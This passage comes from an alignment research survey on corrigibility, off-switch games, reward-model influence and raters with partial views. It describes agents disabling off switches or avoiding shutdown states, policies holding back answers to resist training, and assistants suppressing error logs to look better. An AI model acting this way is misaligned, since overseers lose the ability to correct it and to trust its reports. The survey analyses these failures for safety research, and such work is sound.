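Making the agent as uncertain as possible does not solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness the more actions it can choose from. They also note that their result assumes the person is the only source of information about the reward. If there were another, the agent might disable its off switch and consult that source before deciding what to do.

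Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can make the scheme fail. In his example, a safe route is worth 1 and a risky one 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One system in ten has a sign error and uses 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty system takes the risky route whatever the person recommends, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5 per cent of all cases, the system is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected reward, which makes it negative whatever strategy the person follows.

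Adding a shutdown instruction changes nothing, because the faulty system assigns no benefit to following it. If developers hard-code the system to obey the instruction, the person can achieve an expected reward of 0.9, but this protection fails if the system can avoid the states in which shutdown is possible. Rewarding the system for shutting down does not work either, because systems without the error would then shut down too. The theorems about deference assume that the agent's posterior is correct, so they do not cover these cases.

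One reply is to test the agent's model before trusting it. Carey describes a proposal under which the agent follows the person's recommendations for a trial period, and keeps deferring afterwards if its model predicted them poorly. This catches many wrong models but not all. If the agent cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, it can predict every recommendation perfectly and still choose the bad action later. Carey favours a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system, and the rest of the system must have no incentive to remove the module. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not construct one.

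Other work states more precisely what deference requires. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of human error, and finds that deference depends on the agent's confidence in its own decision compared with its confidence in the person's. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game respects shutdown under four conditions, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. These results are useful for checking a design, but a developer with the wrong model of the person may also be wrong about whether the conditions hold.

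Another reply is that deference should sometimes end. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that an agent with a good model can serve an imperfectly rational person better by acting on inferred preferences than by obeying every instruction. That is true, but an agent with a bad model would also conclude that it should act on its inferences. An optimiser that stops making queries once its posterior is narrow has this weakness. Developers could limit it by sending a fixed share of behaviours to independent judges, however narrow the posterior is.

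### What the policy gradient rewards

Whether an actual training loop creates an incentive to steer depends on which effects of an answer count towards its score. Let w be the parameters of the policy and φ those of the reward model. The labels depend on what the policy produced, so φ depends on w. If training maximised the final learned reward F = E[r_φ(y)] directly, the gradient would have two parts:

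dF/dw = E[r_φ(y) ∇ log π_w(y)] + E[∇_φ r_φ(y)] · dφ/dw.

The first part improves the answers under the current reward model, and the second changes the reward model by changing the labels. Standard policy-gradient methods hold φ fixed during each update and compute only the first part, so an answer gets no credit for making later labels more favourable. This is true even when online training updates the reward model after every batch.

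The policy can still influence what the reward model learns, although the gradient does not reward it for doing so. For example, if the policy stops producing informal answers, people stop judging them. Other choices in the training setup can also favour this influence. If developers run training several times and keep the policy with the highest final proxy reward, they may select a run in which the raters happened to become easier to please.

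When an episode contains several judgements by the same person, the policy has a direct incentive to influence them, because an early action can earn credit for a later rating. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models people whose evaluations change in response to the system. In its example, a recommender can show conspiracy content to a user named Bob. He initially rates this content at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at 100. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at that time, the best policy over more than two steps is always to show him the content. According to the paper, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on engagement implicitly use this objective.

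Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids that result but causes a problem that Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the reward model is trained, the best policy keeps him one. Shortening the period over which rewards count can weaken the incentive to influence people, but it can also create new incentives. The researchers compared eight possible objectives, and each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. Assistance games don't resolve this, because they assume that θ never changes. When the system can change what people want, developers have to decide whose evaluation counts, and they can't settle that by collecting more labels.

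The guarantees discussed here also assume that the policy does not withhold exploration. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how an agent could do this by holding back its best answers to keep training from changing its behaviour.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A policy can also gain by influencing how its current behaviour is judged, and the standard policy gradient does reward this. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only some of what the system did. In one example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so if a package is missing from the log, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation.

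Suppose a skipped installation is worth 0, a visible failure −1 and a hidden failure −2. A rater who thinks that 10 per cent of empty logs hide a failure, and that the rest are skipped installations, values an empty log at −0.2. The rater therefore prefers an empty log to a visible failure, and the resulting labels reward hiding the error even though a hidden failure is the worst outcome. The preference reverses only if the rater thinks that more than half of empty logs hide a failure.

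In general, the rater forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened, s, from the observations o, and compares expected returns under that belief. If o follows from s without randomness, standard training learns

G_obs(s) = Σ_{s′} B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′),

where G is the true return. The policy then maximises how good its behaviour looks. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, relative to a policy that is best under the true return:

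- In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the policy's behaviour by more on average, and the policy looks better as a result.
- In overjustification, the rater underestimates the behaviour by less on average, but the true return is lower. For example, an assistant might fill the log with details that the rater would rather not read, only to prove that it did not skip a step.

They prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these faults, provided that the policy that is best does not also look best. Collecting more labels from the same view does not help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited comparisons.

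A reward model that accounts for the rater's limited view can do better. In simulations of two installation tasks, each with two levels of suspicion, standard training never found the best policy. Training that used the rater's exact beliefs found it in three of the four cases, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return when the labels determine the return up to a constant.

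In other cases, even exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs is not enough to identify the reward. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the labels reveal only an average value for the two outcomes. A reward function can greatly overvalue success with suppressed errors and still fit every label. A posterior that accounts for what the rater can see would remain wide here, so the optimiser could at least detect the uncertainty. An ordinary reward model is trained as if the rater saw everything, so it gives no sign of this uncertainty.

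The optimiser therefore needs to choose what the rater sees as well as which behaviours to compare. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing low-effort judgements based on partial views with high-effort ones based on full views. In the installation example, one look at the suppressed errors could be more informative than any number of labels on the empty log. They also suggest letting raters question the policy about what happened, but nobody yet knows how to make sure that its answers reflect the information it has.
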